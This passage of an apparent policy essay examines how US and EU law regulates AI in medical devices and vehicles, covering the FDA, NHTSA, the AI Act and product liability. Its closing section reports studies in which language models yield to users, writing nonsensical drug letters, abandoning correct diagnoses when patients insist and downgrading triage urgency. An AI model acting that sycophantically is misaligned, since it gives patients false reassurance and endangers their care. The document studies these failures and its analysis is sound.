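Doctronic's agreement forbids first prescriptions, but Utah has since allowed an app from Nolla Health to issue them for acne creams (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app prescribes by itself and a physician reviews the results daily. The app can only choose among preapproved treatments, which limits the possible harm. But it also analyzes pictures of the patient's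 face, which gives the FDA another reason to treat it as a device.

### Is a competency exam a license?

The FDA's idea of testing generative devices for competency has raised the opposite worry, that a federal agency might take over the states' job. Lenz says the approach is modeled on medical training, licensure, supervised practice, periodic reevaluation and public reporting. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

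A doctor with a medical license can handle almost any problem a patient brings and is expected to recognize when to refer someone, while a device authorization covers a stated use. If the FDA authorized an AI assistant for "primary care" after a broad exam, its decision would look a lot like a license. An authorization based on an exam in a narrower task, such as advising patients after hip surgery, would look much less like one.

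Legally, the exam would only supply evidence. FDA authorization would let a company sell a device, but a state could still bar it from prescribing. In *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, McGuireWoods expects clinical AI to remain a support tool even after the FDA's clearance of UpDoc, partly because of state laws on the practice of medicine.

A state that required its own exam could come into conflict with federal law, which bars state device requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. This bar also blocks many lawsuits over devices with premarket approval. It probably doesn't cover a state rule on who may prescribe, but it might cover a state test of the software's accuracy.

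Some people would prefer an explicit licensing system for the software. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarizes a medical journal article that favors a licensure framework because general-purpose models are in clinical use, probably meet the definition of a device and remain largely unregulated. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. The Federation of State Medical Boards wants tighter oversight of AI that diagnoses conditions or renews prescriptions, according to *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026).

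Licensing would at least put someone in charge of software that practices medicine. But it depends on the practitioner staying the same from one day to the next, and a hosted model can change overnight. Suspending a model would also stop every copy in the state at once, whereas a suspended doctor's patients can usually see another doctor.

### Medical records and health claims

The federal health IT office certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but Medicare's payment rules give hospitals and doctors a strong reason to use certified software. Since January 2025, a company that supplies a predictive decision support tool as part of its certified software has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, including its intended use, its training data and how the developer tested it.

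The requirement does not depend on whether the tool is a device. A program that shows doctors the guideline treatments for heart failure may not need FDA review and still come with this description. But the office sets no minimum accuracy, so a company can comply by accurately describing a poor tool. A chatbot that patients download themselves is outside the program. In December 2025 the office proposed dropping the requirement for these descriptions as part of a wider cut to its rules, which would leave doctors with less information about the tools the FDA doesn't review.

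The FTC's authority also doesn't depend on the device definition. Under the FTC Act, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. In 2015 the FTC acted against the marketers of two phone apps, MelApp and Mole Detective, for claiming, without adequate evidence, that the apps could detect signs of melanoma from a photograph.

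The same approach would work for a medical chatbot whose maker advertises its accuracy. Nolla, for instance, reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, and the FTC could ask for the evidence behind that figure. The FTC would have a harder case against a general-purpose chatbot whose developer makes no medical claims. It would probably have to argue that releasing the product without better safeguards was unfair, and show that the injury was substantial.

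In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they measure and limit the harm their companion chatbots may do to children and teenagers. The FTC issued these orders to collect information, not to accuse anyone of breaking the law. They show that the FTC has an advantage over the FDA because it can question a model developer directly even if the developer sells no medical product.

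### Waymo and the closed freeway

Traditionally, NHTSA regulated the car, while states licensed the driver and wrote the traffic laws. AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework* reports that state transportation officials want to keep that division, with state and local governments in charge of the "rules of the road". In an automated vehicle, though, the system that does the driving is part of the car, so a traffic violation may also be a vehicle defect.

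In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. Since July 2026, a California law has let officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the company instead.

California also requires a company to get a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before testing or deploying driverless cars on public roads, under section 38750 of its vehicle code. The department can suspend or restrict the permit if it considers the cars unsafe. A company that carries paying passengers also needs a permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

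Waymo issued a recall over freeway construction zones in June 2026. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Fortune reported the ban in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

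The June repair may have failed, or the November closure may have differed from the situations the repair covered. NHTSA would need to know which before judging whether the recall had worked. California could act without knowing, because it only had to decide whether the cars should be on its freeways in the meantime.

A recall covers every affected car in the country, but the company designs the repair, and a permit restriction gets the cars out of danger sooner. The restriction applies only in the state that issues it, so Waymo's extension of the pause to other states was voluntary. A state without a similar permit system would have had to rely on that decision or on NHTSA.

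California also acted first in 2023, after a driverless car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The state suspended Cruise's permits about three weeks after the crash, and Cruise filed a recall covering 950 cars two weeks later.

The division is less clear for vehicles that need a federal exemption, such as Zoox's robotaxis. NHTSA now sets operating terms for those vehicles, so a company may face both federal and state conditions on the same service. It would then have to obey whichever was stricter, unless federal law overrode the state's rule.

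### When federal law displaces state law

The Safety Act has a preemption clause, under which federal safety standards override some state standards. When a federal standard is in effect, a state may keep its own standard for "the same aspect of performance" only if the two are identical. If there is no federal standard, the clause does not override the state's rule.

The Supreme Court applied this in *Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995), which involved the truck brake standard that an appeals court had partly suspended in *Paccar*. People injured in crashes sued because the trucks lacked antilock brakes, and the manufacturers argued that federal law blocked the suits. The Court disagreed because no federal standard on the subject was in force.

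Automated driving is now in the same position. NHTSA has no standard for how software drives, so states can set conditions. They could lose some of that authority if NHTSA issues its planned competency standards. For example, a federal standard on construction zones could override a state's performance test for them, though probably not its decision to close a particular road. The hardest cases would be permit conditions that limit where a car may go because of how its software performs.

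Complying with a federal standard does not by itself exempt a company from lawsuits, but the standard can block some claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because the federal standard had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraints. A standard that deliberately let companies choose among several ways of handling a construction zone might support a similar defense.

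The U.S. House of Representatives' January 2026 discussion draft of the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* would push NHTSA toward a standard of this kind. It would bar manufacturers from selling an automated driving system without a safety case, and direct the Transportation Department to issue a standard by September 30, 2027, requiring a safety case for each version of the system. The manufacturer would have to explain how the system detects emergency vehicles, personnel and school buses, and how it complies with local traffic laws.

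The draft calls for a motor vehicle safety standard, so the existing preemption clause would apply. How much state authority the clause displaced would depend on what "aspect of performance" a safety case covers. That could be all of driving, or it might be only the duty to write the safety case, in which case states would remain free to judge the driving. The requirement to comply with local traffic laws favors the narrower reading, since it relies on states continuing to write those laws.

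One clause in the draft would make an engaged driving system the "driver", but it is in brackets, which mark language the drafters had not settled. The definition would apply only to certain sections of federal vehicle law, so it would not by itself determine whom a state court should fine. The draft also makes some valuable parts of a safety case optional, including how the company checks software changes before release, and such a change caused Waymo's school-bus fault.

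The U.S. House of Representatives' *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7389) deals more with how NHTSA works. It would require a review of every safety standard every four years and a public plan for future rules. According to Covington, it would also give NHTSA one year to decide on an exemption request. Zoox's case took ten months, so that deadline would not have sped it up.

A House subcommittee forwarded H.R. 7389 on February 10, 2026. Covington's midyear review lists it and the SELF DRIVE Act as bills under consideration, so neither had become law by then. A bill on automated trucks, the BUILD America 250 Act, had gone further, passing a House committee in late May. It would let the federal agency for commercial vehicles override certain state rules, but it does not direct NHTSA to write a framework for cars.

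### When the government withdraws the model

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were not available again until July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

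The effect of such a withdrawal on a medical device has to be inferred. The Commerce Department acts on grounds of national security and foreign policy, while the FDA regulates the device's safety and effectiveness. FDA clearance would not entitle the device maker to keep using the model. If the discharge assistant relied on a withdrawn model, it would stop answering patients even if its maker had complied with every FDA rule.

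The maker could switch to another model, but that could significantly affect safety and require a new 510(k). The withdrawal lasted 19 days, and even a Special 510(k) recently took a median of 29, so the original model would probably be back before the FDA decided on a substitute. The agency could choose not to enforce the requirement during the interruption, but the maker would still have to find out whether the substitute was safe.

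A careful maker would therefore test a second model in advance and ask the FDA to authorize the switch in a predetermined change control plan. That would double some of the testing, and the second model would also need retesting after each update. A cheaper precaution is to design the assistant to fail safely, for example by displaying the hospital's phone number and alerting a nurse, though the hospital would need enough nurses to answer.

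If a car lost access to the cloud, a car with its driving model on board would keep driving, but a cloud-based voice assistant would stop working. This is a nuisance if the assistant only plays music, but a hazard if the carmaker has made it the only way to control something the driver needs.

The 30-day framework does not solve this problem for product makers, because it gives early access to the government. Device companies also can't easily plan around it, because officials would not disclose how it works, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026).

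### A car that monitors the driver's heart

Suppose a carmaker puts sensors in the steering wheel to read the driver's heart rhythm, and a general-purpose model explains the readings aloud. The FDA and NHTSA could each claim part of the product:

| What the car does | FDA's claim | NHTSA's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Displays the driver's pulse for general fitness | Weak, if the maker keeps to wellness claims | The display is vehicle equipment and could distract the driver |
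| Tells the driver that the rhythm suggests atrial fibrillation | Strong, because the software analyzes a heart signal to identify a disease | Weak, unless the warning or a missed one creates a crash risk |
| Stops the car when the driver appears to have fainted | Arguable, because the system detects a medical event | Strong, because the car takes control |

Neither statute gives one agency authority over the whole car. For a product with several functions, the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA review the device function and consider how the other functions affect it. The FDA could therefore examine the heart-rhythm software without reviewing the brakes. It would still consider whether road vibration distorts the reading or the entertainment system can interrupt the warning.

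The language model makes this separation harder to maintain. A carmaker may intend only to display a driver's pulse, but if the driver asks "Is that normal for me?", the model might answer by talking about disease. The company would have to block such answers or obtain FDA authorization for them. NHTSA might be very concerned about a model that discusses a possible heart attack with someone driving at 70 miles per hour, though it would have no reason to care about the diagnosis itself.

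The carmaker might have to report the same fault to both NHTSA and the FDA. NHTSA's deadline for reporting a safety defect is five days. If the carmaker corrects the medical function to reduce a risk to health, it generally has to report the correction to the FDA within ten working days of starting it.

Updates would cause more everyday trouble. The carmaker can change how the car responds to a fainting driver without NHTSA's prior approval, but the same release might alter the heart-rhythm function enough to require a new 510(k). The carmaker would do better to run the medical function as separate software with its own frozen model, so that urgent repairs to the driving software don't have to wait for the FDA.

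## How European product law and the AI Act divide the task

In the United States, two federal agencies would regulate a car that reads the driver's heart rhythm, but no law would cover its AI as a whole. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers AI in every sector and works together with older laws on particular products. Annex I lists those product laws in two groups. Section A includes the laws on medical devices, toys and lifts, and Section B includes those on cars, aircraft and trains. The maker of a Section A product has to follow both the AI Act and the product law. For a Section B product, nearly all the requirements come from the product law.

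The act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. A company that sells one must manage its risks, check the quality of the data used to develop it, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy and cybersecurity. None of these duties applies yet to AI in products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, amended the act to postpone them by a year, to August 2, 2028.

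### How a medical device becomes a high-risk system

*High-risk AI in regulated products*, a help page from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, breaks the Article 6(1) test for high-risk AI into two conditions. The AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by an Annex I law, or be such a product itself. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale.

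For medical devices, the outside body is a notified body, an organization that a national authority has designated to assess products. In the United States, the FDA normally does this review itself. Makers of most devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class, certify their own products, while devices in Classes IIa, IIb and III need a notified body. Software that gives information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, and its class rises if a wrong decision could seriously harm or kill someone. A discharge assistant that advises patients with chest pain would therefore meet both conditions of the high-risk test. A Class I app would not be high-risk under this test, even if it ran on the same model.

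The notified body checks the device against both laws in a single procedure. Notified bodies that already assess medical devices may check the AI requirements too, if an authority has confirmed their independence and competence. They must apply for a separate designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, postponed the duties mainly because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities. They also clarified that if a company has sold at least one unit of a device before August 2, 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design.

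The maker of a scanner with its own frozen algorithm could benefit from this for years. The maker of a discharge assistant built on a hosted model probably couldn't, because it has to switch to a new model whenever the developer retires the old one. Switching models looks like a significant change to the design, though the amendment does not address whether it is.

The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes AI that only provides convenience or user assistance. But any component still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, which limits the effect of the change. For example, the maker of an infusion pump might add a chatbot that explains the settings to nurses. The chatbot's only purpose is user assistance, but it could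 give a wrong flow rate that a nurse then enters. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) came out in May, before the new definition became law, so the final version will have to address such cases under the new wording.

Software that is itself a medical device gains nothing from the narrower definition, because it meets the first condition as a product.

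Device makers may gain more from the Commission's new power to limit duplicate requirements. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must identify where a Section A law already protects people at least as well as a particular AI Act duty, and it may then limit that duty. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three.

Risk management is an obvious candidate, since device makers already have to do it. The power formally extends to Article 25, which covers suppliers, but the Commission would have trouble finding an equivalent in device law. Device law requires makers to control their suppliers but gives makers no legal claim on them.

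### Why cars stay under type approval

European vehicle law relies on type approval. The manufacturer submits a type of vehicle or component to a national authority, which has it tested and approves it before sale. The manufacturer must then build every unit to match the approved type. An ordinary approval from one country is valid throughout the EU.

Lawmakers put vehicles in Section B so that the AI Act would not disturb this system. A driving model can meet the definition of a high-risk system, but only a few articles of the act apply to it. For cars, these mainly require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, for which the act sets no deadline.

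A car's driving model is exempt from most of the AI Act, even though it could kill someone. A voice assistant in the same car that isn't a safety component is not a high-risk system, so the act's ordinary rules apply to it, including the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's driver assistance

On April 10, 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for use in the Netherlands. RDW emphasizes that the driver remains responsible and that the European software differs from the American version. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, and sensors check that they are watching the road.

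The system did not fully comply with UN Regulation 171, the international rule on driver assistance. RDW therefore used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, which heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* describes as an exception for technologies that have no harmonized rules yet.

The review took more than 18 months. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla submitted documentation on more than 400 requirements and the test program included over 4,500 track scenarios and 13,000 rides with customers. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the authority also spent over 3,000 hours on its own tests, on tracks and public roads, and made more than 1,000 test runs. It checked how Tesla had collected its data, and its specialists reviewed the company's statistics. Since the approval, Tesla has had to report to RDW monthly instead of yearly.

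NHTSA did nothing comparable before Americans began using the software. Even so, there is little evidence about rare accidents. RDW used data from 1.8 million kilometers (about 1.1 million miles) of driving in Europe, but a comparison with US drivers requires 275 million miles without a death. By June, Dutch customers had driven 24 million kilometers without what RDW calls "relevant incidents", but that is still only about 15 million miles, and a human supervised all of it.

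Tesla's own safety figures are also in dispute. In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*), and RDW denied that the data had misled it (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*). Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because Tesla asked to keep the safety file sealed (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). RDW's independent tests make it less dependent on Tesla's statistics, but it hasn't published enough for anyone else to check its conclusion.

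After eighteen months of testing, RDW had also accepted a setting that let drivers choose a speed up to 50% above the limit, such as 150 kilometers per hour where the limit is 100. Just Auto reported that Finland and Norway had raised concerns, and that an Estonian official cited speeding but approved the system because drivers remain responsible. In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the margin to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). The system was also renamed Tesla Assisted Driving. Germany had demanded both changes in return for its support, and RDW decided that it didn't need to amend the approval to make them, according to IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026).

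Those governments have influence because an Article 39 approval is valid across the EU only if at least 15 of the 27 member states, with 65% of the EU's population, vote for it. Reuters reports in *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) that the committee did not vote at two earlier meetings and will next meet on December 15. Jakobi wrote in *Tesla Assisted Driving* on December 2 that twelve countries had recognized the Dutch approval, but that everyone involved still wanted technical changes before an EU-wide release. If the vote fails, the national approvals expire after six months.

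The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a nonprofit group, objects to how the EU is making this decision. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains that once the Commission authorizes the exemption, it must propose changes to UN Regulation 171. A vote on one company's product can therefore change the rules for every company. The committee meets in private, and outside groups have no formal way to comment. NHTSA, by contrast, has to publish a proposed standard and take comments on it.

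Tesla trained its driving software itself, so the Dutch case doesn't show how an approval authority would get information from an outside model developer.

### Should medical devices move to Section B?

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of the medical device rules that would move devices from Section A to Section B. Notified bodies would then assess AI devices under device law alone, and the Commission could add AI requirements to that law later. The reform, which is still pending, would also put some software in lower risk classes.

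Industry supports the move. MedTech Europe, the main trade association, argues that device law already requires risk management, clinical evidence and monitoring after sale, and that a second set of rules would add cost and delay without making patients safer. The Commission also presents the change as a way to simplify the rules and avoid duplication.

The European Parliament entered negotiations on the 2026 amendment wanting lighter AI duties for products that sector laws already regulate, including medical devices. The text it agreed with the Council moved only machinery to Section B. The two institutions explain in the preamble that the AI Act covers risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behavior, and so complements the product laws instead of duplicating them.

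They also required the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law by August 2, 2028, to avoid a legal gap. The main argument against moving medical devices is that such a gap could open if the Commission were late or wrote weaker rules.

Industry is right that the two laws overlap, especially on risk management and quality systems. But the Commission can now remove duplicate duties while leaving devices in Section A, which weakens the case for moving them to Section B. A move would also take away a protection that is important for devices built on someone else's model. Article 25, which requires suppliers to help the device maker, does not apply to Section B products, and the Commission does not have to copy it into machinery law. If the device reform followed the same pattern, device makers would lose their best legal means of getting information from model developers.

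### Who answers for the model inside the product

A company that builds a model into a medical device and sells the device under its own name must meet the high-risk duties for the whole system. According to the law firm Freshfields, an organization that uses an AI system also takes on these duties if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A hospital that set up an ordinary chatbot to decide which patients need urgent care could therefore become responsible for it as if it had made the product.

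Article 53, which has applied since August 2025, requires the model developer to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. This information includes the type and origin of the training data and how the developer selected them. The developer may protect its trade secrets, so a device maker can expect a description of the data but not the data themselves. Models with public weights and a free and open-source license are exempt from these documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models.

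Under Article 25(4), as currently worded in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the device maker and its model supplier must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply fully with the act. US law leaves this to negotiation between the two companies. Under the 2026 amendment, violating Article 25(4) can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For medical devices, the rule takes effect with the other high-risk duties in August 2028.

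The company behind the discharge assistant would then be in a much stronger position to ask about known failures or request advance notice of an update. But Article 25(4) doesn't force a developer to accept a device maker as a customer. A developer whose standard terms forbid clinical use, as Google Cloud's did in 2025, could keep that ban.

A related duty has an explicit exception of this kind. If one company turns another's AI system, such as a finished chatbot, into a high-risk system, the original company must provide documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original company clearly specified that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

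Open models cause a different difficulty. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. In principle, then, Alibaba would need a written agreement with any device maker that downloaded Qwen and built it into a high-risk device. It seems unlikely that Alibaba would sign one with every such company, or that a European authority would fine it for refusing.

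Carmakers have less help from the law. They can ask for the Article 53 documentation, but they have no right to a written agreement because vehicles are in Section B.

### One developer, two authorities

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models. Under the amended Article 75, it is also the only authority that enforces the AI Act for a system built on such a model, if the same company or corporate group developed both. This covers a public chatbot from the model's developer. But the article makes an exception for systems related to Annex I products, because authorities with expertise in those products already supervise them.

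| Product | Check before sale | Who supervises the product | Who supervises the general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot from the model's developer | Usually none | AI Office | AI Office |
| Discharge assistant from a small company, on another company's model | Notified body | National authority | AI Office |
| Discharge assistant from the model's developer | Notified body | National authority | AI Office |
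| Car with a driving model distilled from a larger one | Type-approval authority | National vehicle authorities | AI Office, for the original model only |

Suppose a model developer sells its own discharge assistant, and an update makes the underlying model agree with users too readily. People who ask the developer's public chatbot about chest pain get false reassurance, and so do patients using the assistant. The AI Office can act alone in investigating the chatbot, but a national authority has to deal with the assistant, even though the same company made both products and the same update caused the problem.

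The national authority can order the developer to correct the assistant or take it off the market. The developer might comply by adding a rule that shows an emergency number whenever a patient mentions chest pain. The authority cannot order the developer to retrain the model, because only the Commission enforces the rules on models. If the developer refuses to provide information the authority needs about the model, the authority can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The AI Office then has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant.

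The Commission can require changes to a model if the developer has broken the documentation rules or if an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk. A tendency to reassure patients might not meet either condition. In that case, the Commission could not order a fix, and the national authority might not be able to either, because the fault is in the model. In practice, the developer would probably fix it for both products to protect its reputation, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025.

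A small company that uses another developer's model faces the same division, but it deals only with the national authority. A model developer that sells its own device answers to both authorities, although it can give each complete information.

### The new Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 law, will give stronger claims to people injured by defective products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. As under the 1985 law, they will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

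The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. American courts are still working out whether it is one. The directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the finished product's manufacturer agreed to its integration and the component made the product defective. A patient harmed by the discharge assistant could therefore sue the device company, the model developer or both. The liability cap in the developer's contract would not limit the patient's claim.

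The developer would have a defense if the defect came from the assistant's design or from the device company's instructions. A patient would have difficulty finding out alone which company's work was at fault, so the directive lets a court order companies to disclose evidence once the patient presents a plausible case. If a company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court may also have to presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

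Manufacturers usually aren't liable for defects that arose after they put a product on the market. But they can't use this defense when the defect comes from a software update under their control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If the model developer made its hosted model more sycophantic, it couldn't escape liability by showing that the model was sound when the assistant first went on sale.

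## What clinical and driving tests can miss about a model's alignment

American and European regulators judge a medical device or a car mainly by how the finished product performs. A general-purpose model inside that product also has tendencies from its earlier training, such as agreeing with the user, and people disagree about whether product regulators need to examine them.

On one view, the regulator need only establish that the product performs safely in its intended use. The FDA approves some drugs even though nobody fully understands how they work, because trials show they are safe and effective. Similarly, if a discharge assistant gives good advice to a representative sample of patients, the regulator need not consider how the same model would behave as a programmer or a companion. This view gives makers a clear target and fits the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's request for tests of specific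 clinical tasks.

The opposing position is that a model's behavior in cases no test covered depends on its dispositions. For example, a patient may ask whether she can skip her blood thinner for her daughter's wedding. If no test resembled that question, the model's answer depends on how it generally responds to people who hope for a yes.

A simple calculation shows where the two positions differ. Let *u* be the share of real cases unlike anything in the tests, *a* the rate of serious errors in the cases the tests covered, and *b* the rate in the others. The overall rate is (1 − *u*) × *a* + *u* × *b*. Suppose tests have shown that *a* is at most 1 in 1,000, and 2% of patients ask something that no test covered. Without any information about *b*, the overall rate could be as high as 2.1%. If evidence about the model's dispositions justified an upper limit of 5% on *b*, the upper limit on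 the overall rate would fall to about 0.2%. Dispositions therefore matter most for products with a large *u*, and evidence about them helps only if what researchers measure in one setting also holds in another.

### Models that know better and still agree

Sycophancy is the disposition with the most direct medical evidence. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) asked five models to write a letter claiming that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic version instead. The two are the same drug, so the advice makes no sense. Earlier tests had shown that all five models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still wrote the letter for all 50 drugs. Llama 3 8B wrote it for 47, and Llama 3 70B refused for only 21.

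GPT-4 and GPT-4o did much better when the prompt allowed them to refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first. They refused and gave the correct reason for 47 of the 50 drugs. But the reminder works only if the maker knows in advance which fact the user will get wrong. Fine-tuning on 300 examples carried over better to new cases. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o mini refused all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs that were not in its training examples, up from 12. It also became more reluctant to help with sensible requests, some of them based on real drug recalls, and complied with only 15 of 20. Chen and colleagues consider this a successful balance, but the maker of a device that has to pass on recall notices might disagree.

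All five models would have scored nearly full marks on an exam on drug names. The FDA's proposed benchmarking includes attempts to get a device to give false reassurance, so it could detect the problem if the maker's test cases contain false premises.

The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free models in the two most widely used chat assistants. In each trial, a model read one of 1,391 cases and ranked five possible diagnoses. A second AI model, playing the patient, then insisted three times on a particular diagnosis without adding any symptoms. That diagnosis was sometimes close to the right answer and sometimes a disease the researchers had made up, such as "Avernex syndrome".

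| Model | Changed its leading diagnosis when the patient insisted on a close but wrong one | Adopted an invented disease |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 48.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.2% | 50.0% |

MedGemma is a version of Gemma with extra medical training. That training made it much steadier, but it still accepted an invented disease in about a quarter of conversations.

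GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the patient's close but wrong diagnosis in only 15.7% of conversations, but it more often switched to a third diagnosis. A maker that counted only the cases where the model adopted the patient's diagnosis would have missed most of the changes. When a patient expressed doubt without naming a disease, the leading diagnosis changed in 65% of conversations on average. High confidence did little to prevent these changes. After such doubts, MedGemma abandoned 27% of the diagnoses it had rated as most certain, and Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 94%.

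These cases described symptoms in clinical terms that real patients would rarely use, and the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, so a finished product might do better or worse. Stronger models seem to resist pressure better, but not always. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested 20 model configurations under increasing pressure with questions about ten patients' records, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 occasionally gave in.

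Running the device on old patient records, one of the FDA's options for clinical confirmation, would miss this because nobody in those records argues with the device. Conversations with actors, another option, could catch it if the script includes an objection to a correct answer.

A patient's family can have the same effect. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios and asked OpenAI's health service how urgently the patient needed care. In some prompts, relatives or friends played down the symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that in borderline cases this multiplied the odds of a shifted recommendation by 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and that most shifts were toward less urgent care. If 10% of recommendations would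 otherwise shift, an odds ratio of 11.7 would raise that to about 57%, with a range of 29% to 80% across the confidence interval.

The same test found that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly attributes such failures to the test's format, which made the model choose among four lettered answers. In a follow-up, more natural conversation raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, and the models always responded correctly to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. A badly designed test could therefore fail a safe product as well as pass a dangerous one.

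There is also good evidence that a sycophantic model can still help people. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants economic tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting stock prices, and asked which way they were leaning before some of them consulted a chatbot. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet among people who initially leaned in opposite directions, those who consulted the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. The chatbot also made people's answers more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that AI advice would push people further apart.

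This supports judging a product by its results, since a measurable flaw in the model did not make the average decision worse. But the benefit shrank when the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic. Also, none of the participants was frightened or in pain, and a patient who wants to stay home may discount reassurance less carefully than someone dividing money in an experiment.

### People did worse than the models they used

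A model can also give good answers in tests but fail to help the people who use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomized trial at Oxford with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. Some participants worked through scenarios with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

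| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people who used a model, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

Information got lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. Two people described the same kind of brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

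Only part of this is an alignment problem. A model that answers when a doctor would first ask about other symptoms has a disposition that training could change. If a user ignores a correct suggestion, the fix may instead be a clearer screen or a shorter answer. Regulators have to care about both, because the patient gets the wrong care either way.

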